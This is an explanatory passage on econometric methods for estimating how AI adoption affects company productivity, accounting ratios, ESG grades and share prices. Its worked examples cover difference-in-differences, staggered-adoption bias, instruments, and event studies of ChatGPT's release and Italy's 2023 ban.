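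Better statistical methods can't fully solve the problem. Foster, Grim and colleagues explain in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity* (2017) that most methods yield only "revenue productivity" unless researchers have data on prices and quantities. *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (2022) proves that, when companies charge different prices, revenue data reveal neither the production function nor productivity unless the researcher adds assumptions about demand. *Identification and Estimation of Production Function and Consumer Demand Function* (2026) shows that revenue data can be enough if the researcher assumes monopolistic competition, in which many sellers each offer a slightly different product. That assumption may not hold in industries such as cloud computing or airlines.

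For some companies, even the quantity of output is hard to define. A bank's loans, for example, are only a small part of the services it provides. Acharya and colleagues exclude financial companies from their sample, partly because the Cobb-Douglas production function fits such companies poorly.

### Three meanings of "operating efficiency"

Some researchers use "operating efficiency" to mean asset turnover, a company's revenue per dollar of assets. This ratio rises when a company sells more from the same shops and machines, but also when the company sells a building and rents it back. Asset turnover does not include costs, so the fee a company pays for AI does not change it.

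Other studies use cost ratios, where a lower figure is better. Acharya and colleagues calculate three, each as a share of sales: production cost, which is the cost of goods sold; non-production cost, which is selling, general and administrative expenses (SG&A) minus research and advertising; and total operating expenses. The invented company's total operating expense ratio rises from 80% to 81% when it buys AI, and to 83.5% when it also cuts prices, although it spends no more than before the cut.

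The third approach compares each company with the best performers in the data. Data envelopment analysis, the best-known method of this kind, builds a frontier from the companies that get the most output from each mix of inputs, without assuming a Cobb-Douglas function. If the best companies could produce 125 from the inputs that the invented company uses to produce 100, the invented company scores 0.8. If those leaders adopt AI and can then produce 130 from the same inputs, its score drops to 0.77, even if its own inputs and output stay the same. A single error in the data for a leading company can also shift the scores of many others.

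Different definitions of performance can lead to different conclusions, even within one study. *Forecasting financial distress in dynamic environments* (2025) cites research on Chinese listed companies in which AI had no association with "gross" operational efficiency and a negative association with "net" operational efficiency. A reader who sees only "operational efficiency" in a summary can't tell which result it refers to.

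### Profit, and where the AI bill goes

The EBITDA margin excludes interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, while the net margin deducts them. Return on equity is net income divided by shareholders' equity. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of US banks, uses both return on equity and return on assets, which is net income divided by total assets.

Return on equity depends heavily on how much a company borrows. If the invented company, with its AI service, borrowed 10 at 7.5% interest to buy back its own shares, its equity would fall from 40 to 30 and its net income from 8.25 to about 7.7. Its return on equity would rise from 20.6% to 25.6%, although it would be earning less.

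The effect of AI spending on these figures depends on whether the company rents AI or builds it, and most rent it. Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), an accounting firm's guide, explains that under US rules a customer of a cloud AI platform normally gets access to a service and never takes possession of the model. The subscription is therefore an expense of the period. Fees for connecting a company's own products to an outside model are generally a cost of revenue. The international standards that apply to listed companies in the EU and UK lead to similar treatment. The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Customer’s Right to Receive Access to the Supplier’s Software* (2019) treats access to a supplier's cloud software as a service that the customer receives over the life of the contract.

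A US company can often put the cost of linking an AI platform to its own systems on the balance sheet as a prepaid expense, which it then charges to operating costs over the contract. It must expense staff training immediately. Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* describes an exception in which a company buys a six-month subscription to a coding agent, uses it only to build one qualifying piece of software, and may count the fee as part of the software's cost. If the same developers also use the tool for maintenance and research, the company can't simply divide the subscription among its projects by headcount.

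Capital expenditure is therefore a poor indicator of AI adoption outside the few companies that build data centres. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds mostly no significant link between the two and offers this explanation. Google, one of the exceptions, forecast capital spending of $175–185 billion for 2026, much of it for AI.

Renting and building also affect the profit measures differently. Suppose the invented company had spent 1 on building its own software, which would last four years. It would record amortisation of 0.25 a year. EBITDA excludes amortisation, so the EBITDA margin would include none of the software's cost and stay at 20%, against 19% for renting. The net margin would be 8.8% instead of 8.3%. Renting would cost four times as much over the four years, so the gap in net margin partly reflects a real difference in spending.

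Even companies that rent the same AI service can book its cost differently. *AI Token Costs and MD&A Disclosure* (2026), a guide from the law firm Troutman, lists cost of revenue, general and administrative costs, and research and development among the options. An AI fee booked as research would appear in Acharya and colleagues' total but not in their production or non-production ratio. Many companies may not know the full amount they spend, since only 26% of respondents in a KPMG survey cited by Troutman reported a comprehensive view of their AI costs.

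### Market value

Tobin's q is, in principle, what investors would pay for a company divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Researchers use the assets' book value instead because accounts report it. Some divide the value of the shares by shareholders' equity alone, which would give the invented company 3.0 instead of 2.0.

Book value leaves out much of what a company builds for itself, such as know-how, customer relationships and most research. A company rich in these has a high q even if investors are not especially optimistic about it. Peters and Taylor's total q, which Acharya and colleagues also use, adds an estimate of this intangible capital to the denominator.

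An advantage of q is that it can respond before any profit arrives, because share prices reflect expected earnings, but it also responds to investor enthusiasm. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* cites the shoe company Allbirds, whose share price rose by more than 600% after it announced that it would rename itself NewBird AI, before it had sold anything under the new name.

### ESG grades

An ESG rating reflects an agency's judgement, so researchers can't calculate it from a company's accounts. The agency typically scores environmental, social and governance indicators, weights the three scores and converts the total into a grade. With weights of 30%, 30% and 40% and scores of 60, 50 and 70, for example, the total is 61. Agencies choose their own indicators and weights, so two agencies can grade the same company differently. *How Can Generative AI Promote Corporate ESG Performance?* (2026) uses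 ESG performance as its outcome for companies listed in mainland China from 2012 to 2024.

Researchers usually number grades to use them in a regression, with 1 for the lowest. This treats every step as equally large, although moving from the worst grade to the next may take much less improvement than moving from the second-best to the best. Grades also move in jumps, so a company can improve for years without changing grade, or change grade after a small improvement.

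The changes to the invented company have no fixed effect on its grade. Layoffs raise its profit and TFP but could lower its social score, depending on how the agency treats dismissals. The agency might not notice the AI service unless the company wrote about it.

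## What it takes to show that adoption caused a change

A company that adopts AI publishes only one set of accounts, so nobody can see what it would have earned otherwise. Researchers have to estimate those earnings from companies that did not adopt AI.

Their usual method is difference-in-differences: the change among adopters minus the change over the same period among comparable non-adopters. Suppose that revenue per employee moved like this:

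| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | $200,000 | $224,000 | +$24,000 |
| Non-adopters | $100,000 | $115,000 | +$15,000 |

The estimate is $9,000 per employee. Comparing the groups only after adoption would give $109,000, but adopters were already $100,000 ahead before they had AI. Looking only at adopters would give $24,000, which includes growth that companies without AI also had. The $9,000 is an estimate of the average effect on the companies that chose to adopt, and other companies might gain more or less.

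### The fixed-effects regression

With thousands of companies and many years, researchers usually run a regression with two-way fixed effects:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β × AIᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is the outcome for company i in year t. AI equals 1 from the year the company adopts, and 0 otherwise. α is a constant for each company, which removes whatever stays the same about it, such as a long-established brand. γ is a constant for each year, which removes whatever affects all companies equally, such as inflation. The error term ε holds everything else, and β is the estimated effect of adoption. With two groups and two periods, β equals the $9,000 from the table.

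The estimate depends on which fixed effects are used. Without the company constants, β in the example would be $109,000. Some researchers add a constant for each industry in each year, so that they compare a bank only with other banks. This keeps an industry boom from being mistaken for an effect of AI, but it can overstate the benefit of adoption, because a company's direct rivals are the ones most likely to lose customers when it adopts AI. Rice and Guerrini use company and quarter constants, and three of their five main outcomes are growth rates. For those outcomes, the company constants remove permanent differences in growth rates between companies, which helps because adopters were already growing faster.

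Researchers also have to decide whether to count every company equally. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) show how much this can matter, using an expansion of public health insurance in some US states. When they counted each county equally, they estimated that the expansion raised adult deaths by 0.1 per 100,000. When they weighted counties by population, they estimated that it lowered deaths by 2.6 per 100,000. The first figure is the effect in the average county, and the second is the effect on the average adult. Similarly, the effect of adopting generative AI on the average company may differ from its effect on the company where the average employee works.

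### Parallel trends

The $9,000 is an effect of AI only if adopters' revenue per employee would have risen by $15,000 without AI, as it did at the other companies. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. It allows the two groups to start at different levels, but no data can confirm it, because nobody can observe how the adopters would have done without AI.

The main objection is that companies choose whether to adopt. Baker and colleagues explain that parallel trends can still hold if the choice depends only on permanent differences, because these cancel out in the subtraction. The assumption is much harder to defend if the choice depends on temporary ups and downs. If a retailer loses 10% of its sales in a bad year, buys an AI system in response and recovers the next year, as it would have done anyway, the recovery looks like an effect of AI. The same error arises if managers invest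 in AI because they expect large orders.

Whether parallel trends holds also depends on the unit of measurement. The adopters in the example gained $9,000 more than the others, but they grew by 12% while the others grew by 15%, so the estimate is positive in dollars and minus 3 points in percentages. The assumption can hold in both units only under special conditions, for example if adoption is effectively random. A researcher who uses logarithms, which approximate percentages, needs a reason to think that percentage growth would have been equal without adoption.

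The usual check is an event study, which estimates a separate gap between adopters and controls for each period before and after adoption. The gaps before adoption should be close to zero. In Rice and Guerrini's matched data on AI of all kinds, the employment-growth gaps in the five earlier quarters they tested were statistically indistinguishable from zero, individually and together. But each gap has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so a gap in a single quarter had to reach about 0.6 points to be statistically significant. They estimate an effect of about 0.95 points after adoption, so the check could have missed a pre-existing gap more than half that size.

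In their lecture slides *Linear Panel Event Studies*, Sun and Shapiro warn about this lack of statistical power and about "pre-test bias", which arises when researchers keep only the studies that pass the check. In some of those studies, chance will have hidden a real trend.

Acharya and colleagues include a placebo test in their study of AI installations up to 2021. They assign fictitious adoption dates at random to companies that never adopted, and find no gain in innovation. This is reassuring about their method in general, but it can't rule out selection, because the real adopters chose AI rather than being picked at random.

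### Other changes, wrong dates and affected rivals

A causal estimate also requires that nothing else changed at the adopters when they adopted AI. A new chief executive may bring in AI, close two divisions and replace the sales team in the same year. Rice and Guerrini mention restructuring plans that coincide with AI announcements as a risk that matching cannot remove. If companies typically move their data to the cloud to use AI, the estimate measures the combined effect of the move and AI.

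Control variables can help, but only if adoption doesn't affect them. Suppose AI raises productivity by 3%, and one point of that comes from extra research that AI makes worthwhile. A regression that controls for current research spending could then show an effect of only 2%. Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling for each company's research spending before it adopted AI.

The adoption date also has to be right. Suppose AI raises output by 2 from the moment a company adopts it, and a study compares the four years before the recorded date with the four years after. If the recorded date is two years late, half the "before" years already include the gain. The average gain is 1 before and 2 after, so the estimate is 1 instead of 2. A date two years too early also gives 1, because half the "after" years have no gain. Companies may also change their behaviour before they adopt, for instance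 by freezing recruitment when managers sign the contract. In that case, Baker and colleagues suggest using the announcement date as the start.

Measures based on earnings calls are especially likely to misdate adoption, because staff could have used the tools for a year before anyone mentioned them to investors. Rice and Guerrini's two-quarter rule can add a further delay.

Finally, adoption by some companies must not affect the others. If an adopter takes sales of 3 from a non-adopting rival of the same size, the difference-in-differences estimate adds the rival's loss to the adopter's gain and comes to 6, although the industry's total sales have not changed. Acharya and colleagues report that productivity fell by 0.7% at companies that did not adopt AI, which they consider consistent with competition or other spillovers.

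Spillovers can also benefit the comparison firms. *The Innovation Tax*, the study of US banks, estimates that adoption by one bank raises returns at banks of similar size. If so, its comparison banks also benefited, and the fall in return on equity that it attributes to adoption is too large. The paper lists such spillovers as the main threat to its estimate of that fall.

### When early adopters become the comparison group

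Even if all of these conditions hold, the fixed-effects regression can give a wrong estimate when companies adopt in different years. In an invented example, three companies called Early, Late and Never would each increase their output by 1 a year without AI. Early adopts AI in year 2, which adds 2 to its output that year and 6 in year 3, as its staff learn to use it. Late adopts in year 3 and gains 2.

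| Output | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 103 | 108 |
| Late | 90 | 91 | 94 |
| Never | 80 | 81 | 82 |

Suppose first that a researcher has data only on Early and Late. Between years 1 and 2, Early grows by 3 and Late by 1. The difference of 2 is Early's correct gain from AI. Between years 2 and 3, Late is the new adopter and the regression uses Early as its control. Late grows by 3, but Early grows by 5 because its gain from AI has risen from 2 to 6. The estimate for Late is therefore 3 − 5 = −2, although Late gained 2 from AI. Using only the gains from AI gives the same result, 2 − (6 − 2) = −2.

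The regression averages the 2 and the −2 and returns zero, but the true average gain over the three company-years with AI is 3.3. If Early's gain in year 3 had been 10, the regression would have returned −2, even though neither company lost anything from AI.

Econometricians call a comparison "forbidden" when it uses companies that have already adopted AI as controls for later adopters. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2021) shows that these comparisons don't bias the estimate if each company's gain stays constant over time. Gains from AI are unlikely to stay constant, because companies need time to learn and the tools keep improving.

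They also derive the weight that the regression gives to each company's gain in each year. It is proportional to:

1 − share of years in which the company uses AI − share of companies using AI that year + average share over all companies and years

Suppose that 80% of companies use AI in the last year of a study and that the share averages 45% over all years. For a company that has used AI in 90% of the years, the formula gives a last-year weight of 1 − 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.45 = −0.25, so the more this company gains in that year, the lower the estimate. An 80% share is realistic for Chinese listed companies, since Shen and colleagues classified more than 80% of them as AI users in 2022. In Acharya and colleagues' sample, only 20% of companies ever adopted AI and none did so before the halfway point, so the weight can't be negative for a company present throughout the period.

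A large re-examination of published work suggests how often the choice of estimation method matters. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 results from 116 economics papers with newer methods. The sign changed in 12.0–14.9% of comparisons, partly by chance. Hull puts the probability of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at only 0.7–2.4%.

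*Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) applied the same approach to 355 results from two business journals and found that they held up less well. The sign of the estimate changed in 18.0–25.1% of comparisons, and in 7.2–10.2% the sign changed and the old and new estimates differed significantly. Disagreement was concentrated in data where units enter and leave, and in studies where every unit eventually adopts. Firms often enter and leave company panels because they list, merge or go bankrupt. However, the comparisons for each method come from fewer than 30 papers, and dropping a single paper can change the overall figures noticeably.

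### Cleaner comparisons

The newer methods exclude companies that already have AI from the control group. Sun and Abraham (2021), in *Estimating dynamic treatment effects in event studies with heterogeneous treatment effects*, propose an estimator that groups companies by adoption date. It measures each group's gain relative to companies without AI at each length of time from adoption, then averages the gains across groups.

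This works in the example when Never is the control. Early's output rises by 8 between years 1 and 3 and Never's rises by 2, so Early's gain in its second year with AI is 6. The first-year gain is 2 for both Early and Late. The researcher still has to choose how to average these gains. Averaging by company-year gives 3.3, while averaging the first-year gain of 2 and the second-year gain of 6 gives 4. Without Never, the researcher could not estimate any gain in year 3, because every company would have adopted AI by then.

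Sun and Abraham also show that an ordinary event study can mix effects from different periods. It may then show a trend before adoption where none exists, only because some groups gain more than others. According to de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, it can also show no trend when there is one.

Rice and Guerrini report both kinds of estimate for AI in general over 2010–2025. In the simple regression, annual employment growth falls by 1.43 percentage points after adoption and annual revenue growth by 2.04. With the Sun–Abraham method, the estimated falls are 0.95 and 1.14 points. Both methods show declines, but the simple regression's estimates are about 50–80% larger.

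Acharya and colleagues use a stacked design instead. For each adoption year, they build a separate data set covering five years before and five years after. It contains that year's adopters, the companies that never adopt, and later adopters until they adopt. They then stack these data sets and run one regression, with separate company and year constants for each data set. A company can serve as a control in several data sets, so they adjust the standard errors for its repeated appearances.

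Matching deals with a different problem, which is that adopters differ from non-adopters. Rice and Guerrini estimate each company's probability of adopting from its size, margins, debts and growth over the previous eight quarters. They then pair each adopter with the non-adopter in the same sector that has the closest probability. Before matching, adopters' average employment (in logs) was half a standard deviation higher than non-adopters', and afterwards the gap was 0.01. The matched data contain 1,296 of the 2,756 adopters, so the results describe fewer than half of them. Matching also can't balance characteristics missing from the accounts, such as the quality of managers.

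Synthetic difference-in-differences builds a control from several companies instead of looking for one twin. Suppose an adopter's revenue grew by 3% a year before adoption, while company A grew by 2% and company B by 6%. A mixture of 75% A and 25% B also grew by 3%. If A then grows by 2% and B by 4%, the mixture grows by 2.5%. An adopter that grows by 3.5% has gained one point. The method also gives more weight to those earlier years that best predict the later ones:

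effect = (adopters after − weighted adopters before) − (weighted controls after − weighted controls before)

*The Innovation Tax* uses this method to compare 41 banks that mentioned generative AI with 85 that did not. It argues that the method does not need ordinary parallel trends because the weights reproduce the adopters' earlier path. But the weighted group must also match how the adopters would have performed afterward without generative AI. If the adopting banks also raised salaries or bought a competitor in 2023, weights based on earlier years would not reveal it.

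### Instruments

Some researchers look for an instrument, a variable that shifts adoption but affects performance only through adoption. Suppose 40% of companies with a certain hiring tie adopt AI, compared with 20% of those without it, and productivity grows by 5.0% in the first group and 4.6% in the second. The tie adds 20 percentage points to adoption and 0.4 percentage points to growth. If the tie affects growth only through AI adoption, adoption raises growth by 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2 percentage points, at least for the companies that adopted because of the tie.

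Even a small effect of the instrument on growth through something other than adoption can bias the estimate a lot. If the tie also adds 0.2 points to growth by bringing in better engineers, the true effect of AI is 1 point, half the estimate. The bias is larger when the instrument has a weaker link to adoption, because the method divides the instrument's effect on growth by its effect on adoption.

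Acharya and colleagues use an instrument of this kind, which Babina and colleagues developed. It measures how closely a company's hiring of science and engineering staff in 2010 tied it to universities that were strong in AI research. They argue that companies formed these ties before AI became a commercial success and so were not preparing for it. They add that the AI-strong universities are not simply the most prestigious ones, since only 11 of the 44 are in the US top 20. They also control for ties to the top ten.

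The instrument would fail if graduates of these universities improved companies in other ways, for example through better software or statistics. It also relies on a company's ties in 2010, which never change, so company constants would absorb them completely. Acharya and colleagues therefore replace the company constants with industry constants, which brings back the permanent differences between companies that their main design removes.

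The results for patents suggest that this is a serious problem. In the main design, the coefficient three years after adoption is 0.175, or about 19% more patents. With the instrument, Acharya and colleagues report a coefficient of 6.118, which would mean roughly 450 times as many patents. They take this result as support for their findings. It seems much more likely that companies with strong ties to these universities already patented far more, with or without AI.

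Another common choice is the average adoption rate among other companies in the same industry or region, on the assumption that a company is more likely to adopt when its peers do. But a boom in demand can both lead a whole industry to adopt AI and raise everyone's profits. Rivals that adopt AI can also affect a company directly by taking its customers.

Adding industry-by-year constants to remove the boom creates a new problem. Suppose four of the ten companies in an industry use AI. The instrument, the share of the other nine that use AI, is 33% for an adopter (three of nine) and 44% for a non-adopter (four of nine). Within the industry, the instrument now predicts adoption only because the researcher left each company out of its own average, so it contains no outside influence on adoption.

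Policy can also serve as an instrument. From 2019 China's government designated a series of cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, as pilot zones for AI. Companies there may adopt AI earlier than similar companies elsewhere. The instrument would fail if the government picked cities whose companies were already improving faster, or if the zones brought subsidies, tax relief or better research institutes that help companies regardless of whether they use AI. Some researchers instead use the zones in a plain difference-in-differences comparison. The comparison measures the effect of the whole policy, and because cities joined in different years, it can also have the staggered-adoption problem.

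### Why ChatGPT's release is not a simple experiment

OpenAI released ChatGPT in most countries at once. The release date is attractive to researchers because hardly any listed company had a say in it. But the simultaneous release left no group of companies without access to serve as a control, and in a regression, the constant for each year absorbs any effect the release had on all companies equally.

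The remaining option is to compare companies by their exposure to generative AI. Suppose the technology adds 2 percentage points to growth at highly exposed companies and 1 point at the others. The comparison would show only the 1-point difference between the two groups, which is half of what the highly exposed companies gained.

The difference can even have the wrong sign. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille work through an example in which one group receives twice as much of a treatment as the other. If heavy users of AI use two units and light users use one, and each unit adds 1 to output at the heavy users and 3 at the light users, then the heavy users gain 2 and the light users gain 3. The estimate is −1, although both groups gained.

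If researchers base exposure scores on the jobs companies had before ChatGPT's release, companies could not have chosen their scores in response to it. But exposed companies differ from other companies in more than their exposure. Software companies, for example, have high scores, and many hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting jobs by early 2023. A researcher who compares them with restaurant chains has to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the end of that hiring boom.

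*The Innovation Tax* treats OpenAI's release of the tool as an outside shock to banks, but it compares banks that mentioned generative AI from 2023 onwards with banks that never did. The banks chose whether to use the tool and whether to write about it, so the usual objections to comparing adopters with non-adopters still apply.

### Claims about how AI works

Many papers also claim to identify the channel, for example that AI raises productivity through innovation. In a common test called mediation analysis, the researcher shows that adopters become more productive, shows that they innovate more, and then adds innovation to the productivity regression. If the estimated effect of AI falls from 3 to 2, the researcher concludes that a third of the effect works through innovation.

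The last step needs the extra assumption that no hidden factor affects both innovation and productivity. Even a perfect experiment on AI would not guarantee this, because it would randomise AI but leave each company to decide how much to innovate.

Suppose that a lottery gives AI to half of all companies, and that neither AI nor innovation affects productivity. Half the companies in each group have good managers, who raise productivity by 4. Every company with AI innovates, and so does every well-managed company without it.

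| | Innovates? | Average productivity gain |
|---|---|---|
| With AI (half well managed) | Yes | 2 |
| Without AI, well managed | Yes | 4 |
| Without AI, badly managed | No | 0 |

Companies with and without AI both have an average productivity of 2, so the lottery correctly shows no total effect. But once the researcher adds innovation to the regression, innovation appears to raise productivity by 4, which is the gap between innovators and non-innovators among companies without AI. AI itself appears to lower productivity by 2. Since AI raises the share of innovators from 50% to 100%, the estimates are a gain of 2 through innovation and a direct loss of 2. Both are wrong, entirely because the researcher can't observe which companies have good managers.

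Acharya and colleagues avoid this step. They estimate the effect of adoption on patents, inventors and productivity separately, so each estimate needs only the assumptions of their main design. But separate estimates can't establish that the extra patents caused the extra productivity, because a company that becomes more productive for some other reason also has more money to spend on research.

### A checklist for reading these papers

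- What does the study count as AI, and how many of its years come after November 2022?
- Could adoption have started well before or after the recorded date?
- Does the regression include a constant for each company, or only for each industry?
- How many companies never adopt, and does the result hold with a method that excludes earlier adopters from the controls?
- Does the study show the gaps before adoption, and how large a gap could it have missed?
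- How many adopters remain after matching?
- Did the researchers measure their control variables before adoption?
- Could adopters have gained at the expense of the companies in the control group?
- If there is an instrument, how else could it affect performance, and is the new estimate believably close to the original?
- If the paper names a channel, what else could have changed both the channel and the outcome?

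## What investors expected: share prices after ChatGPT

Share prices let researchers study ChatGPT's effect long before any gain could appear in company accounts. Within days of the release, investors were trading on their guesses about which companies would profit. Researchers have measured those guesses for US companies after the release, and for Italian companies in April 2023, when Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks.

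### How an event study works

In principle, a company's shares are worth the future profits that investors expect, with distant profits counting for less. News that changes those expectations should move the price at once. An event study measures the part of the move that the wider market doesn't explain. Suppose a share usually rises by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. If the market rises by 1% on the day of the news and the share rises by 3%, its abnormal return is 1.8%. The sum of abnormal returns over several days is the cumulative abnormal return.

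A share price reflects the profit that shareholders expect to keep, which can differ a lot from the gain in productivity. The company in the earlier example saves $1.5 million a year with AI. If it keeps the whole saving for ever, and investors discount future profits at 10% a year, its shares gain $15 million in total value before tax. If its competitors buy the same tool and all of them, including the company, cut their prices by the amount saved, customers get the saving and the shares gain nothing. The staff are equally productive in both cases. The share price also doesn't change on news that investors already expected.

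### From 19,265 tasks to a share portfolio

In the main US study, *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2024), Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo score the 19,265 tasks that a US database lists for 923 occupations. A task scored 1 if ChatGPT could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software built on top of ChatGPT, and 0 otherwise. Adjusting a telemarketer's sales script, for example, scored 1. About 14% of tasks scored 1 and 22% scored 0.5.

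An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. If 4 of its 20 tasks score 1 and 6 score 0.5, its exposure is 35%. The researchers then averaged the exposure of occupations across each company's workforce, using job titles from LinkedIn and other online profiles as of March 2022. This gave scores for 2,518 listed US companies, with a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. IBM and 3M were among the most exposed large companies, and Starbucks and Walmart were among the least.

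They sorted the shares into five groups by exposure and calculated the return from buying the most exposed group and selling the least exposed short, which means borrowing the shares and selling them. If the whole market falls, the loss on the first group and the gain on the second roughly cancel out, so the result mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. They weighted companies by market value, so large companies count most.

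From 30 November to 14 December 2022, the most exposed group earned 0.44% a day more than the least exposed, after adjusting for the market, or almost 5% over the 11 trading days. The gap was 0.35% a day after also adjusting for company size, value, profitability and investment. It was similar within industries and when the researchers left out the information and professional services sectors, which include most technology companies. The gap was larger among companies with more data of their own. The researchers see such data as a reason new competitors might struggle to copy the gains.

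Like any comparison by exposure, this one misses any effect ChatGPT had on all companies alike. Even the bottom group had an average exposure to AI of 26%, compared with 44.5% in the top group.

### What happened to jobs and profits

The latest version also follows the companies after the release. The table compares a company with another whose exposure is one standard deviation lower.

| Outcome | Measured up to | Difference |
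|---|---|---|
| Cumulative abnormal return | 14 December 2022 | +1.7 points |
| Analysts' forecasts of 2023 earnings per share | May 2023 | +2.6% |
| Job postings in highly exposed occupations | August 2023 | −11% |
| Employees in highly exposed occupations | December 2023 | −0.6% |
| Quarterly gross profit as a share of assets | September 2024 | +0.13 points |

Neither forecast nor actual revenue changed significantly, so the researchers conclude that the gains come from lower labour costs. To test this, they separated each occupation's core tasks from its supplemental ones. Correcting errors is a core task for a proofreader, so a tool that does it could replace the proofreader. Preparing maintenance manuals is a supplemental task for an architect, who could use the time a tool saves to win contracts.

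Across the US, occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher had 8% fewer job postings after the release. Their hourly wages were about 0.6% lower, but this difference was not statistically significant. When all the exposure came from core tasks, wages fell by a statistically significant 1.4%. When it all came from supplemental tasks, postings and wages rose.

The job-postings result also holds when the researchers compare occupations within the same company and month, so it can't be explained only by struggling companies employing more exposed staff. But this comparison doesn't account for a slump that hit one occupation across all companies, such as the fall in demand for programmers after the pandemic hiring boom. The data end nine months after ChatGPT's release, when most companies had barely begun to use it, so an 11% drop seems too fast for AI alone to explain.

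The profit gain is about the right size to justify the rise in share prices. An extra 0.13 points a quarter is about 0.5% of assets a year. If that gain lasted forever, it would be worth about 4% of assets at a discount rate of 12.3%, which the researchers use in their own valuation. For a company worth twice its assets, that is about 2% of market value before tax, close to the 1.7% that investors added. The researchers' calculation from analysts' forecasts implies a much larger rise of 6.7%. Both estimates depend on AI having caused the difference between companies. Gross profit excludes many office wages and any AI subscriptions that companies book as overheads, so it could miss both savings and costs.

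Dessaint (2025), in the conference comments *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, questions whether the conclusion is built into the exposure score, since a score based on halving the time for a task may pick out the tasks where AI replaces people. He also points out that helping workers with supplemental tasks should make a company more valuable, yet the estimated effect on share prices is negative for a company exposed only through such tasks. No real company is likely to be that extreme, but by the same estimates (0.380 for core exposure, less 1.937 times the supplemental share), the effect turns negative when supplemental tasks make up about 20% of exposure. Perhaps investors expected workers or customers to keep the gains from supplemental tasks, or perhaps the split between core and supplemental tasks doesn't separate replacing workers from helping them very well.

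### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority unexpectedly ruled that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy until 28 April. Researchers could now compare companies that lost the tool with companies that kept it, which ChatGPT's release had not allowed. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues matched 228 Italian listed companies with 228 from elsewhere in the EU and the UK, by industry, size and return on assets. They counted companies in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed. They left out finance, which is also highly exposed, partly because European banks were in turmoil at the time.

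During the ban, exposed Italian companies trailed other Italian shares by about 4%, while exposed companies in the matched group elsewhere in Europe beat other shares by 4.7%. The difference between the two gaps is 8.7 percentage points, and more than half of it comes from the comparison group. Other measures of exposure, such as how often managers mentioned AI on earnings calls, gave estimates between 6.8 and 9.2 points. The researchers found no similar pattern in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's government debt, so exposed companies don't seem to fall more than others whenever there is bad news about Italy.

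Losing a chatbot for four weeks can't plausibly cost a company 9% of its value. If a company is valued at 15 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit would lower its value by only about 0.6%. Italian programmers also found ways round the block within days, according to evidence the researchers cite. Investors may have feared longer bans or stricter European rules, which would fit the finding that exposed shares did not rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned. The estimate also weights companies by market value, so unrelated news about one or two large Italian telecoms companies could have moved it.

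The ban had no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole in this version of the study. *Boardwalk Empire* (2024) quotes the same researchers' earlier estimate of a market-wide loss of 1.3–1.8% within days. The abstract of the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), does not mention any effect on company values. It concentrates on financial analysts in Italy, who issued fewer and less accurate forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts. The Italian results therefore support the idea that investors linked exposed companies' prospects to generative AI, but they are a poor guide to how much the technology is worth.

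### Labour savings, enthusiasm or lower prices

The US price gap may reflect expected labour savings, because the companies whose shares and earnings forecasts rose later advertised fewer exposed jobs and earned more gross profit. Excitement about technology shares alone would not obviously explain this pattern, or a gap of similar size outside the technology sector.

On the day that OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, signalled that interest rates would soon rise more slowly, and US share prices jumped. Lower expected interest rates most help companies whose profits lie far in the future, which may include companies with many office workers. The adjustments for company characteristics should remove some of this effect, but one two-week window isn't enough to tell how much remains. Whelan (2025), a conference discussion with the same title as the paper,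 *Generative AI and Firm Values*, suggests looking at more events, such as the release of a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and directly at analysts' beliefs about profits.

Whelan also asks whether the shock changed expected profits or the rate at which investors discount them, and cites earlier research in which uncertainty alone raises share prices. A company that pays out $1 next year and increases the payment by 4% a year after that is worth $16.70 at a 10% discount rate (1 ÷ 0.06). If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, average growth is still 4%, but the company is worth $22.20, because the higher growth rate raises its value by more than the lower one reduces it. Share prices of exposed companies might therefore have risen merely because investors became less sure how AI would affect those companies.

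Competition, by contrast, would make share prices understate the gain in productivity. The 2023 version of the US study, by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, has some evidence that investors worried about competition. Finance and transport companies lost value overall after ChatGPT's release, and in real estate the more exposed companies did worse than the less exposed. The researchers suggest that new competitors might displace existing companies in some industries. In Italy, the ban hurt small and young companies more than large and old ones, which Bertomeu and colleagues interpret as a sign that ChatGPT was helping the small and young companies catch up.

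The evidence does not justify choosing a single explanation, but the labour-savings account explains more of the US results than the other two. It explains the direction of those results better than their size.

### A premium for talking about AI

Ca' Zorzi, Manu and Lopardo studied what managers say about AI rather than the work their staff do. In *Verba volant, transcripta manent*, a 2025 European Central Bank working paper, they used language models to measure how S&P 500 companies discussed generative AI on earnings calls. Using difference-in-differences on data that end in 2023, they estimate an average share-price gain of 2.4% a quarter after ChatGPT's release.

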